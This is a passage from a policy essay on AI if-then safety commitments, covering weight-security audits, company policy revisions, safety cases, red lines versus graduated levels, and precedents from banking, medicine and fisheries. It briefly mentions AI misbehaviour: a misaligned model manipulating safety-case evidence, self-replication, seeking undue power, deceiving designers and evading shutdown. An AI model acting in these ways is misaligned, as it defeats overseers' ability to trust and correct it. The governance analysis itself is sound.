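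Such duties can work. In *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, Lori Bennear (2007) studied fourteen American states that made factories plan how to reduce toxic chemicals. Factories there cut their toxic releases more than factories in other states. Bennear could measure this because factories had to report their releases, but AI developers have no comparable figure for the risk that someone will steal a model.

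### What an auditor can check

Suppose a commitment requires the chance of theft to stay below 1 percent a year. A developer would need about 300 years without a theft to show this with 95 percent confidence, and it might not notice every theft. Staged attacks give faster evidence. If 20 independent attacks all fail, an auditor can be 95 percent confident that such attacks succeed less than about 14 percent of the time. But this applies only to attackers no better than the testers, and a developer can't hire the equivalent of a major intelligence agency.

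Specific safeguards are much easier to check than results. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second. An auditor could quickly confirm that the limit was in place, and copying the weights over the network would take nearly 12 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But if the next model is just as dangerous and a tenth of the size, a thief could copy it in 28 hours even if the developer followed the rule.

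A rule that copying must take at least ten days would adapt to the smaller model, and an auditor could still check it with simple arithmetic. Stelling and colleagues recommend such figures, which they call key control indicators. In their scheme, a developer whose model reaches a given level of risk must meet a matching figure for its safeguards and explain why that figure keeps the remaining risk acceptable. The explanation matters because even a good figure covers only part of the danger. The ten-day rule, for example, would not stop someone from carrying the model out on a hard drive.

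Safeguards against misuse involve the same choice. In 2023, Anthropic expected experts to spend at least "many dozens of hours" per subject trying to get dangerous help from an ASL-3 model. By 2025, it instead required evidence that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get such help consistently. It declined to set the number of hours or a pass mark, partly because these depended on how quickly it could detect and fix a jailbreak. The hours requirement is easy to check, but a weak team could meet it without finding much. The newer wording more directly addresses whether the safeguards work, but someone has to decide what "highly unlikely" means.

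### How three companies describe one safeguard

The table compares what three companies' policies have required for the security of weights when a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Policy | Requirement | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Attackers without state backing are unlikely to be able to steal the weights, and states can't do so cheaply. A list of measures is attached | Whether each measure is in place, and whether staged attacks fail |
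| Anthropic, May 2025 | The company is "highly protected" against most attackers, with evidence under four headings | Whether the evidence covers each heading and is convincing |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The company keeps protections at least as strong as its existing ones | Whether any protection has become weaker |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | The company hardens its security if a model reaches, or is forecast to reach, the "high" risk level | Whether security improved, but not whether it improved enough |
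| OpenAI, April 2025 | The company follows listed practices, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits | Whether it follows each practice |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | The company chooses from a range of security levels | Very little until it chooses one |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Security roughly matches the second of RAND's five levels | Whether a skilled attacker with a small budget fails |

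OpenAI's early promise, which the Carnegie Endowment paper quotes, was the hardest to break because almost any improvement would have satisfied it. OpenAI later moved towards prescribing specific practices. Google DeepMind moved towards requiring a result, and said it was adopting the principles behind RAND's security levels but not the concrete measures RAND also lists.

Anthropic's 2026 policy also includes recommendations for the whole industry. For models that could help a novice make a known type of weapon, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that theft won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely. It expects this to require precautions against "opportunistic theft", which is close to what its 2025 policy required for less dangerous models. Anthropic still promises to do more itself than it recommends for the industry.

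### The ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's 2023 list of measures for ASL-3 models ranged from sweeping its premises for intrusions to setting traps for hackers. In October 2024, the company dropped the list from its requirements so that it could adapt its safeguards more easily. The remaining requirements mainly specified the result that the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic published a similar list on its website, with details such as fake model weights to attract thieves, but described these plans as "non-binding".

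Karnofsky recalled that employees disagreed about whether that result included stopping colleagues with authorised access to the weights. One auditor could therefore have passed a security system that another failed, even if they agreed on the facts.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before activating the standard, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats it covers. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so the employees who thought the standard covered their trusted colleagues had the better reading of the old text. The new term is misleading because Anthropic defines it by access, not skill. Anyone who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights counts as sophisticated. The policy still doesn't make clear whether employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models count as insiders.

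Anthropic argued that a weapons catastrophe would require many people to have unguarded access to the model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. It added that few employees could steal the weights, which is a fair reason to think that insider theft is improbable. The argument about widespread access is weaker, since one employee who published the weights would give everyone unguarded access.

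Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had added more than 100 security controls to meet the standard. Under one of them, any employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access later expires automatically. This makes theft harder for a lone insider, even though the standard no longer required protection against most such insiders.

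Anthropic's limits on outgoing data were only "preliminary". The company expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. An auditor who asked only whether Anthropic limited outgoing data would have found that it did, even though the limits could not yet be relied on to stop a thief.

The standard kept one number, an expectation that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. Anthropic reported 5.2 percent and considered the commitment fulfilled. The figure included "security-adjacent" roles, so a slightly stricter definition might have put the company below the range. The share of employees working on security is also weak evidence of whether a thief would succeed.

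Requiring a result may also encourage compliance with only the letter of a rule, a problem critics usually associate with prescribed safeguards. Karnofsky worried that Anthropic had neglected duller improvements while concentrating on limits on outgoing data. During the period he was describing, the standard mainly specified a result and didn't mention those limits, so the company chose that focus itself. When nobody can measure the result directly, a company may substitute a few impressive safeguards for it, perhaps because they are easier to present as evidence than hundreds of small repairs.

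### A result no one can deliver

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines each security level by the attackers it should stop. The attackers' budgets are for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers | Approximate budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | $10 million |
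| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | $1 billion |

RAND pairs each level with measures that could plausibly achieve it, but says that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If a commitment required SL5 for a certain capability, no company could build a model with that capability and comply. This could be the right policy for a sufficiently dangerous model, but whoever writes the rule should acknowledge that it is a ban for now. Otherwise a company may sign it hoping that SL5 will become achievable, then drop it when that doesn't happen.

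Requiring a list of measures instead of a result would make compliance possible, but a company could take every measure now available and still have its model weights stolen by a determined state. A duty to plan has the same weakness. At its research-acceleration threshold, Anthropic promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, a promise it can keep even if all the projects fail.

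Anthropic's recommendation for the industry at this threshold is more demanding, because it covers theft by teams backed by leading states. Anthropic suggests that meeting it would probably require security roughly at SL4. But SL4 isn't meant to stop a state's top-priority operations, and a model that could greatly accelerate AI research would be an obvious target for one.

Anthropic partly avoids this problem by excluding attackers who are bound by a credible safety regime. If the United States and China had both joined one, for example, their companies wouldn't need to treat the other country as a threat to their model weights. The companies could then achieve the required result, but this depends on a treaty that doesn't exist.

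A clearer rule would separate the two obligations, so that effort on security isn't mistaken for security itself. The developer would have to take the best available measures immediately, and could not build the more dangerous model until it had achieved the required result. An auditor could check the measures every few months.

### Written safety arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three common arguments for AI models: that the model lacks a given dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had it, and that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

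A safety case can connect measures to a result. For example, a developer might claim that a criminal gang is unlikely to steal its model's weights. It would list the ways a gang could get in, such as through an employee's laptop, a software supplier or a bribed engineer, and show what blocks each one. It would support each step with evidence, such as the results of staged attacks. A critic could challenge a particular step, for instance by pointing out that the limit on outgoing data assumes a larger model than the one being protected. If the developer only listed its measures, the critic wouldn't know what each one was supposed to achieve.

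Anthropic's 2025 policy required something similar, a report making an affirmative case that the company had met the ASL-3 standard. The public version matches each part of the security standard to the measures Anthropic took, but Anthropic gives no results from its simulated attacks, so outsiders can't see how well those measures worked.

Karnofsky, who worked on the report, found it useful inside the company. Collecting the evidence in one place exposed the weakest points. Later, when employees considered loosening a safeguard, people often objected that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The need to explain changes is a modest restraint, and it still allows those that someone can justify.

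A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. An independent adviser had failed to scrutinise it properly. AI developers face the same temptation to assume their systems are safe, and they have much less experience of how those systems fail. Anthropic also warns that once AI models do much of the research behind a safety case, a misaligned model could manipulate the evidence.

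Safety cases are most useful where people understand the risk too poorly to prescribe measures but well enough to recognise a bad argument. Karnofsky thinks lists of measures make sense for ASL-3, which companies now understand moderately well, but not yet for higher levels. For those, he would prefer a system inspired by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which developers choose their methods but must make the case that the risk is low.

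### Who has to be persuaded

Whereas a drug company has to persuade a regulator that can refuse approval, Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to persuade its own chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. These two also decided what ambiguous wording in the policy meant. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would see the decision before the company went ahead, but the policy didn't require their approval. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, "not substantive outcomes". The company had thus replaced prescribed measures with a required result without having any outsider judge whether it had achieved that result.

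Anthropic's current policy is somewhat better. In it, the company recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their models are safe, and whether the arguments are good enough. The policy also provides for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationships with its staff. These reviewers would see a nearly complete risk report and publish their disagreements, but they could not stop a release, since the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision in most cases.

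Anthropic must arrange a review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, though that review may be private. Otherwise, a review is required only if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research-acceleration threshold. Anthropic can meet this threshold by expecting progress to double, but the review requirement depends on its conclusion about a particular model. It could therefore declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast and still argue that no existing model had crossed it, and that its duty to persuade an outsider had not begun.

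## Graduated levels or a single red line

Whoever writes an if-then commitment also has to decide how many triggers it needs. A graduated scale has several, and each adds safeguards to those required at lower levels. A red line is a single limit that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards they have.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels formed a scale, and so do the tiers in OpenAI's framework. A model at OpenAI's "High" tier needs safeguards before release, and one at "Critical" needs them during development too. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had four tiers, but the company dropped the lower two in April 2025.

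### Levels from the laboratory

Anthropic loosely modelled its levels on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for work with microbes.

| Biosafety level | Typical microbes | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ones not known to make healthy adults ill, such as harmless strains of *E. coli* | Handwashing and basic good practice |
| 2 | Ones of moderate hazard, such as *Salmonella* | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that could create a spray |
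| 3 | Ones that can kill if people inhale them, such as the tuberculosis bacterium | All open work in cabinets, in rooms where air flows only inwards |
| 4 | Deadly ones that often have no treatment, such as the Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets, or full-body suits with their own air supply |

A laboratory director can usually look up a microbe's biosafety level before work begins, because doctors have already seen what the microbe does to patients. An AI developer has to build at least part of a model before testing which level it belongs to. That level can also change after release, as users find better ways to prompt the model.

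AI development is more like experiments that make a virus more dangerous. In 2011, two research teams reported making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers then halted such work for a year while scientists and governments argued about its risks and the containment it needed. So even in biology, the levels gave little guidance when the work itself created the hazard.

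The analogy also fails at the top of the scale. People know how to build and run Level 4 laboratories, but nobody knows how to contain a model far more capable than today's, and Anthropic's first policy left ASL-4 undefined.

### The case for levels

Graduated levels keep safeguards in proportion to the danger, so a developer doesn't need strict security for a model that can do little harm. They also let a company practise while the stakes are lower. At ASL-3, Anthropic learned how to run classifiers in live products and deal with the customers the classifiers blocked, which would have been harder to learn during an emergency.

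Graduated levels can prevent one test result from suddenly bringing an enormous obligation. In the earlier example, a developer faces a $4 billion penalty if it hides a result and someone exposes it. If reaching a single red line costs the developer $3 billion, it will admit to reaching the line only if the chance of exposure is above 75 percent. If that cost is split across three levels at $1 billion each, a chance above 25 percent is enough at each level. This advantage depends on the penalty staying large at every level. If the penalty also fell to a third, the required chance of exposure would return to 75 percent.

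Anthropic removed its higher levels in February 2026, but wrote that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below its research-acceleration threshold, with less demanding safeguards.

### How a scale gives way

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a child whose parents have told him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades about without going deeper, then goes a little deeper. Soon the parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Schelling calls this "salami tactics". They work when there is no sharp division between a small breach and a large one, so no single step seems worth a fight.

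Suppose that giving up every limit on a scale would add $12 billion of expected harm, and that critics will fight a concession only if it adds more than $2 billion. If the scale has four equal steps, each concession adds $3 billion and the critics resist. If it has eight, each adds $1.5 billion, so the critics accept them all and every limit is lost. Critics who looked ahead would fight the first concession, but they would have to persuade other people that it would lead to the rest.

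Anthropic's levels gave way somewhat like this:

- In October 2024, the company changed what happens when a model can copy itself and survive on its own. This had been a trigger for stronger safeguards, but became a "checkpoint" that leads to more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic had decided that the abilities it first described did not require ASL-3 protection.
- In March 2025, it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".
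- In February 2026, it stopped defining future levels, because it had found that listing specific controls for them was "overly rigid". It kept the term ASL for protections already in place.

GovAI notes that Anthropic had never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards it removed. Each change has a reasonable defence, and Anthropic may not have planned the sequence, but it kept the level it had reached and removed the higher ones before they could constrain anything. The scale also had no final level at which the company would stop for good, because each level was meant to set the safeguards that would allow work to continue.

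This doesn't show that a red line would have lasted. Anthropic dropped its closest equivalent, a pledge to pause, in the same revision.

### Schelling's case for a line

The main theoretical argument for red lines comes from Schelling's work on focal points. A focal point is an option that people expect one another to choose because it stands out. For example, two strangers who have to meet in New York but can't communicate may each go to Grand Central Station at noon because that seems the obvious choice.

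Enemies at war can use focal points to limit the fighting. Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026), a blog post of extracts from Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, discusses poison gas in the Second World War. A rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, while "no gas" was simple enough for each side to expect the other to recognise it. Similarly, it is hard to explain why an army that may use ten nuclear weapons may not use eleven.

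The line against using nuclear weapons held even though some were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling's Nobel lecture (2005), recounts that people also opposed apparently harmless exceptions. Some objected to digging canals with nuclear explosions, for example, because they feared it would get the world used to such explosions. The line also grew stronger the longer it held. In 1964, President Lyndon Johnson cited "19 peril-filled years" without nuclear attacks as one reason any decision to use the weapons was so grave.

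But Schelling's argument applies best to rivals who can't negotiate in detail or enforce an agreement. He points out that with enough time and lawyers, the two sides in Korea could have drawn a border almost anywhere. A government regulating its own companies can publish five thresholds and send inspectors to check them. The case for a simple line is therefore stronger between the United States and China than within either country.

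A focal point also has to be visible. The whole world would learn of a nuclear attack, but a model could cross a capability limit inside a data centre without outsiders noticing.

### The trouble with placing a line

Nuclear weapons are obviously different from conventional ones, whereas AI capabilities mostly improve gradually. Suppose that danger begins somewhere between 40 and 100 on a scale of capability, with every point equally likely. A single red line at 70 would have an even chance of being too late. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, governments would have to draw the line at 43, which would forbid about 27 points of harmless progress on average. With graduated levels, they could require modest safeguards at 43 and tighten them as they learned more.

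A red line also encourages activity just short of it. During the Korean War, the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese bombing raids came from North Korea. According to Schelling, Chinese aircraft from Manchuria briefly touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. An AI company could similarly stop training just below a limit and then improve the model with better tools.

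People who dislike a line can also weaken it by making exceptions in advance. Schelling describes how John Foster Dulles, the US secretary of state in the 1950s, wanted to remove the taboo on nuclear weapons, partly by finding occasions when using them would seem acceptable. For AI, the exceptions people want would often be good ones. A strict ban on models that can hack without human help would have stopped Anthropic from giving Claude Mythos Preview to companies that used it to repair their software. Allowing defensive uses seems right to many people, but the line would no longer be simple, because someone would have to decide what counts as defence.

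### The Beijing statement

Scientists from China and the West proposed red lines in March 2024 at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 signatories included Bengio, Hinton, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs. The table summarises the five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

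| Subject | What no AI system should do | What someone would have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Whether general permission counts as approval |
| Power | Act to "unduly" increase its power and influence | What is undue |
| Weapons | "Substantially" help people design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial |
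| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out attacks by itself that cause "serious" losses | How large a loss is serious |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently" mislead its designers or regulators about the other four | How often is consistently |

Four of the five red lines depend on a word of degree, and nobody has specified what degree would cross the line. The limit on replication is clearer because it depends on human approval, but that approval will mean less as research is automated and staff have time to check a smaller share of the work. Claude already writes most of the code that Anthropic merges into its products.

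Mythos Preview has arguably crossed the limit on a system's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The limit had no practical effect because no government had adopted it.

To enforce their limits, the signatories proposed that governments register models and training runs above certain thresholds, and that countries meet common standards to gain access to global markets. Developers would also have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines. This puts the burden of proof on developers, as advocates of an early halt want, but still leaves the problem of deciding what evidence is enough.

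*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that Chinese officials who met the scientists were enthusiastic. The dialogues later turned to more immediate work. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists priorities such as protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the safeguards on leading models.

### The Global Call and its deadline

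In September 2025, campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, has also signed. It is one of the companies for which METR's index lists no published safety framework.

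The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, define red lines as prohibitions that apply "under any circumstances". But they also count the Seoul commitments as a precedent, and those let a company continue if it reduces the risk enough. The campaign offers examples of red lines without endorsing any particular one. They range from a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons to a ban on systems that people cannot immediately shut down.

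This openness probably helped to attract signatures, but it postponed the hardest part of the negotiation, which is agreeing where each red line should go. Agreeing that biological weapons or loss of control deserve a red line is much easier, and the organisers report that the same six areas of risk came up at every workshop they held. Their suggested timetable was also less ambitious than the call itself. By the end of 2026, they envisaged either a UN resolution inviting negotiations or a statement by willing countries launching them.

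As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign wanted, although the subject had gained attention. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 speeches at September's General Assembly debate mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. The Security Council also held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called on governments that month to agree on red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

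The main obstacle was American opposition. Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that President Trump told the Assembly his country "totally rejects" efforts to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI. He and President Xi Jinping still disagreed when they met in Shenzhen in November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

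The two leaders did agree that people should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side explained how this would work. Their countries had reached a similar understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Both agreements fit Schelling's theory, because whether a person makes the decision is a simpler question than how capable a model is. But neither government had to concede much, since neither seems to have wanted to hand such decisions to AI. An outsider would also have trouble checking whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

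The UN's leadership now has a later deadline and a broader goal. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework within a year. The next day, he described cooperation to the Security Council in terms that sound more like a graduated scale than a single red line: common baselines for frontier AI, common ways of evaluating risks, and "the safeguards those risks demand" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

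### Levels that end in a line

A rule can combine graduated levels with a red line. The EU's AI Act attaches stricter duties to riskier uses of AI and bans a few, such as certain kinds of social scoring. This works fairly well for uses because lawmakers can describe them in advance.

OpenAI's framework similarly requires a halt to development when a capability reaches "Critical", but only until the company has specified safeguards that it considers adequate. The company can therefore end the halt itself, whereas a red line would bind it whatever safeguards it had.

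A stricter design would end the scale at the highest level for which tested safeguards exist. Developers could not train a model that they expected to exceed that level, and only an outside body could add a new level. Undefined upper levels would stop development, whereas at Anthropic they disappeared. Developers would have a strong reason to help define the next level, but also to argue for safeguards that were easy to provide. Because the limit would move, it would be a weaker focal point than a permanent ban.

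Permanent lines make more sense for acts with a natural boundary, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons. The proposed ban on systems that nobody can shut down is a harder case, because if inspectors ordered a developer to switch off a model, they would be testing only the copies they knew about.

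## How trigger rules have worked outside AI

Bank regulators, central bankers, medical researchers, fishery managers and presidents have made if-then commitments, and many of these have since been tested. Five well-documented cases show some of the ways such rules hold or fail, but five are too few to show how often the rules succeed.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and repaid its debts. It absorbs losses before they reach depositors or the government fund that insures them. Until 1991, American regulators had wide discretion over what to do when a bank's capital ran low, and they preferred to work with banks informally. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, sampled 72 such cases. In about half of them, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (1991), the process neither raised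 the bank's capital nor corrected the underlying problem. GAO called for a "tripwire system", and later that year Congress passed one, known as prompt corrective action.

The triggers are capital ratios. The table shows the main one, the ratio of capital to assets weighted by risk, but banks must meet other ratios too.

| Category | Capital ratio | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | Nothing |
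| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | Limits on some kinds of deposit |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | The bank must carry out a plan to restore its capital |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Stricter measures, which can include dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators close the bank, normally within 90 days |

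Federal regulators assign each bank to a category based largely on figures it reports each quarter, but they also send examiners. They can delay a closure only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance fund, agree and document their reasons.

The rule was little tested at first because few banks failed before 2007. GAO's *Modified Prompt Corrective Action Framework Would Improve Effectiveness* (2011) reports that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, all at a cost to the insurance fund. Another 25 banks failed without first falling into those categories. The median loss was 27.7 percent of assets at the failed banks that had gone through the process and 29.1 percent at those that had not. After adjusting for the banks' condition, GAO estimated that the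 process had reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

That comparison probably understates the benefit, because it includes only banks that failed. Another 46 banks that went through the process closed or merged at little or no cost to the fund, and 30 recovered. FDIC officials also told GAO that banks often hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds, and the comparison can't count any banks that stayed out of trouble as a result.

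The main weakness was that capital is a lagging indicator. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in loans and $100 million in capital, a ratio of 10 percent. If borrowers will never repay $60 million of the loans, but the bank hasn't yet recorded the loss, it still reports 10 percent when the true ratio is just over 4 percent. GAO found that bad loans at the banks that later failed began in 2006 to outpace those at healthy banks, years before most of the failures.

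Regulators often saw the trouble coming, as more than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average. The law allowed regulators to act during that time but required them to act only once a bank met the trigger. In many cases they took no formal action or waited until the final days before the bank met the trigger or failed. A separate review by the regulators' inspectors general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2011) concluded that regulators had implemented the rule appropriately but that its reliance on capital had limited its effect.

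GAO recommended that bank regulators consider earlier triggers, such as the quality of a bank's loans. The regulators considered such triggers but had not added any when Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023. The failures cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $22.5 billion, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). Both banks had reported strong capital in 2022. Regulators had identified numerous concerns at both as early as 2018 but had issued no enforcement actions.

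### The Federal Reserve's unemployment threshold

On 12 December 2012, the Federal Reserve (2012) said that it expected to keep its main interest rate between zero and 0.25 percent at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5 percent. This also depended on the Fed's forecast of inflation one to two years ahead being no more than 2.5 percent, and on people's longer-term expectations of inflation remaining stable. The Fed wanted businesses and households to borrow and spend, and they were more likely to do so if they believed that rates would stay low.

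The committee that sets interest rates also judged whether its conditions still held, although another agency produced the unemployment figures. The promise applied only until unemployment reached 6.5 percent, and it didn't commit the committee to raising rates at that point. The committee said it would also consider other information.

Unemployment was just under 8 percent at the time, and the Fed considered the threshold consistent with its earlier guidance, which had pointed to mid-2015. But unemployment fell much faster than the guidance implied, partly because people left the workforce, and reached 6.7 percent by February 2014. In March, the Fed dropped the threshold and said it would look at a wide range of information about jobs, inflation and financial markets. It didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5 percent.

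The Fed therefore kept its promise, even though it rewrote its guidance just before the threshold was reached. The new wording also served the original purpose, because the Fed used it to tell people that rates would probably stay low for longer. Anthropic's February 2026 revision, by contrast, removed a restriction on the company, and a late rewrite is much less suspicious if it extends a commitment than if it ends one.

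One committee member, Narayana Kocherlakota, voted against the change to vaguer guidance because he thought it weakened the credibility of the Fed's commitment to bring inflation back up to 2 percent. Unemployment is among the most carefully measured numbers in economics, yet within fifteen months a threshold based on it no longer gave the committee the information it wanted about the economy.

### Stopping rules in clinical trials

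Researchers who test a drug often check the results while the trial is running, so they can stop early if the drug is clearly helping or harming people. But each check is another chance to mistake luck for a real effect. If researchers check five times and use the usual 5 percent standard each time, a drug with no effect has about a 14 percent chance of seeming to have one. Statisticians therefore set boundaries that require stronger evidence than the 5 percent standard at each check, especially the early ones. A result that crosses a boundary is the trigger, and the usual response is to stop the trial.

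The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested three drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats in people who had survived a heart attack. These irregularities are associated with sudden death, so doctors widely believed the drugs would save lives, and many already prescribed them. The investigators designed the trial to test only whether the drugs were beneficial. DeMets and Friedman recount in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* that an independent monitoring board reviewed the plan in March 1987, before any patients had enrolled, and added a statistical boundary for stopping the trial if the drugs appeared harmful. The board called it "advisory" because it wanted to remain free to stop before or after the boundary was crossed.

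The board first saw results in September 1988, with coded labels that hid which group was taking the drugs. The table shows the sudden deaths at each stage, including some from September that clinics had not yet reported. The last column gives the probability that at least that many of the deaths would occur in the drug group if the drugs had no effect. The calculation assumes each death was equally likely to occur in either group and does not adjust for the board checking the results more than once.

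| Results | Deaths on drugs | Deaths on placebo | Chance if the drugs had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1988, as the board saw them | 19 | 3 | 1 in 2,300 |
| September 1988, with late reports | 22 | 10 | 1 in 40 |
| April 1989, two of the drugs | 33 | 9 | 1 in 7,400 |

The September results would have crossed the boundary for harm, but the board thought there were too few deaths to justify a recommendation and chose not to learn which group was which. With the late reports included, those results would not have crossed the boundary. In January 1989, the data centre warned the government institute funding the trial that the results had become more extreme. In March, the board learned which group was taking the drugs and asked the staff to check the treatment codes and search for unreported deaths. In April, it recommended stopping two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. By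 then, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of 730 patients taking them had died from any cause, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo.

The board let the trial of the third drug, moricizine, continue with a new design. The original trial had given every patient active drugs during a short introductory period, so nobody could tell whether the drugs were causing deaths at that stage. The new trial gave some patients a placebo during its two-week introductory period. By July 1991, 15 people taking moricizine and three taking the placebo had died suddenly during those two weeks, and the board recommended ending the trial.

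This is the most encouraging of the five cases. The people who decided were not selling the drugs, had set the boundary before seeing any results, and stopped a treatment that most specialists believed in. They also used their discretion fairly well. A rigid rule would have stopped the trial in September on figures that soon looked much weaker, and doctors might have kept prescribing the drugs. But waiting exposed patients to seven more months of dangerous treatment, and the board could have investigated the September figures at once.

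The trial also shows the danger of relying on a proxy. The drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, which doctors had treated as a sign that the drugs would prevent deaths. Developers take a similar risk when they use questions about biology to judge whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

### The Bering Sea snow crab

The Alaska Administrative Code's *Bering Sea C opilio Tanner crab harvest strategy* allows the snow crab fishery to open only if the total weight of mature crabs is at least 25 percent of the amount that could support the largest sustainable catch. At that threshold, crabbers may take mature males at a third of the rate that would produce the largest sustainable catch. The permitted rate rises with the stock, reaching three-quarters when the stock is at full size.

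Government scientists estimate the stock from a trawl survey every summer. Expert committees and a regional council then set a ceiling on the catch, and the Alaska Department of Fish and Game decides how much to allow. The department can be stricter than the rule requires, for instance because it doubts the estimates, but it can't open the fishery when the stock is below the threshold. For the 2025 season, the ceiling was 26.6 million pounds and the department allowed a catch of 9.3 million, according to its figures.

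More than 10 billion snow crabs disappeared after 2018. The 2019 survey found far fewer young crabs, and the 2020 survey was cancelled because of the Covid-19 pandemic, which left two years between surveys instead of one just as the population was collapsing. Managers set the 2020 limit at 45 million pounds. Fortune (2022) reports that the 2021 survey found just enough adults to keep the fishery open, and the Alaska Department of Fish and Game allowed a catch of 5.6 million pounds. In October 2022, the stock was below the threshold, and the department closed the fishery for the first time. The department's *2022/23 Bering Sea Snow Crab Season Closed* (2022) acknowledged the "substantial impacts" on crabbers and their communities.

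The fishery stayed closed for two seasons. It reopened in October 2024 with a limit of 4.72 million pounds, which surprised many fishermen, according to KUCB (2024), a local radio station. The limit nearly doubled the next year.

Officials followed the rule despite the cost, but fishing doesn't seem to have caused the collapse. *The collapse of eastern Bering Sea snow crab* (Cody Szuwalski and colleagues, 2023) links it to a marine heatwave in 2018 and 2019, during which many crabs probably starved. An earlier closure could have spared some crabs, but it couldn't have prevented the heatwave. The closure may have helped the survivors recover, though nobody can say by how much.

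Unlike a pause by a single AI company, the closure applied to every boat in the fishery, so nobody lost crabs to a rival who kept fishing.

### The red line in Syria

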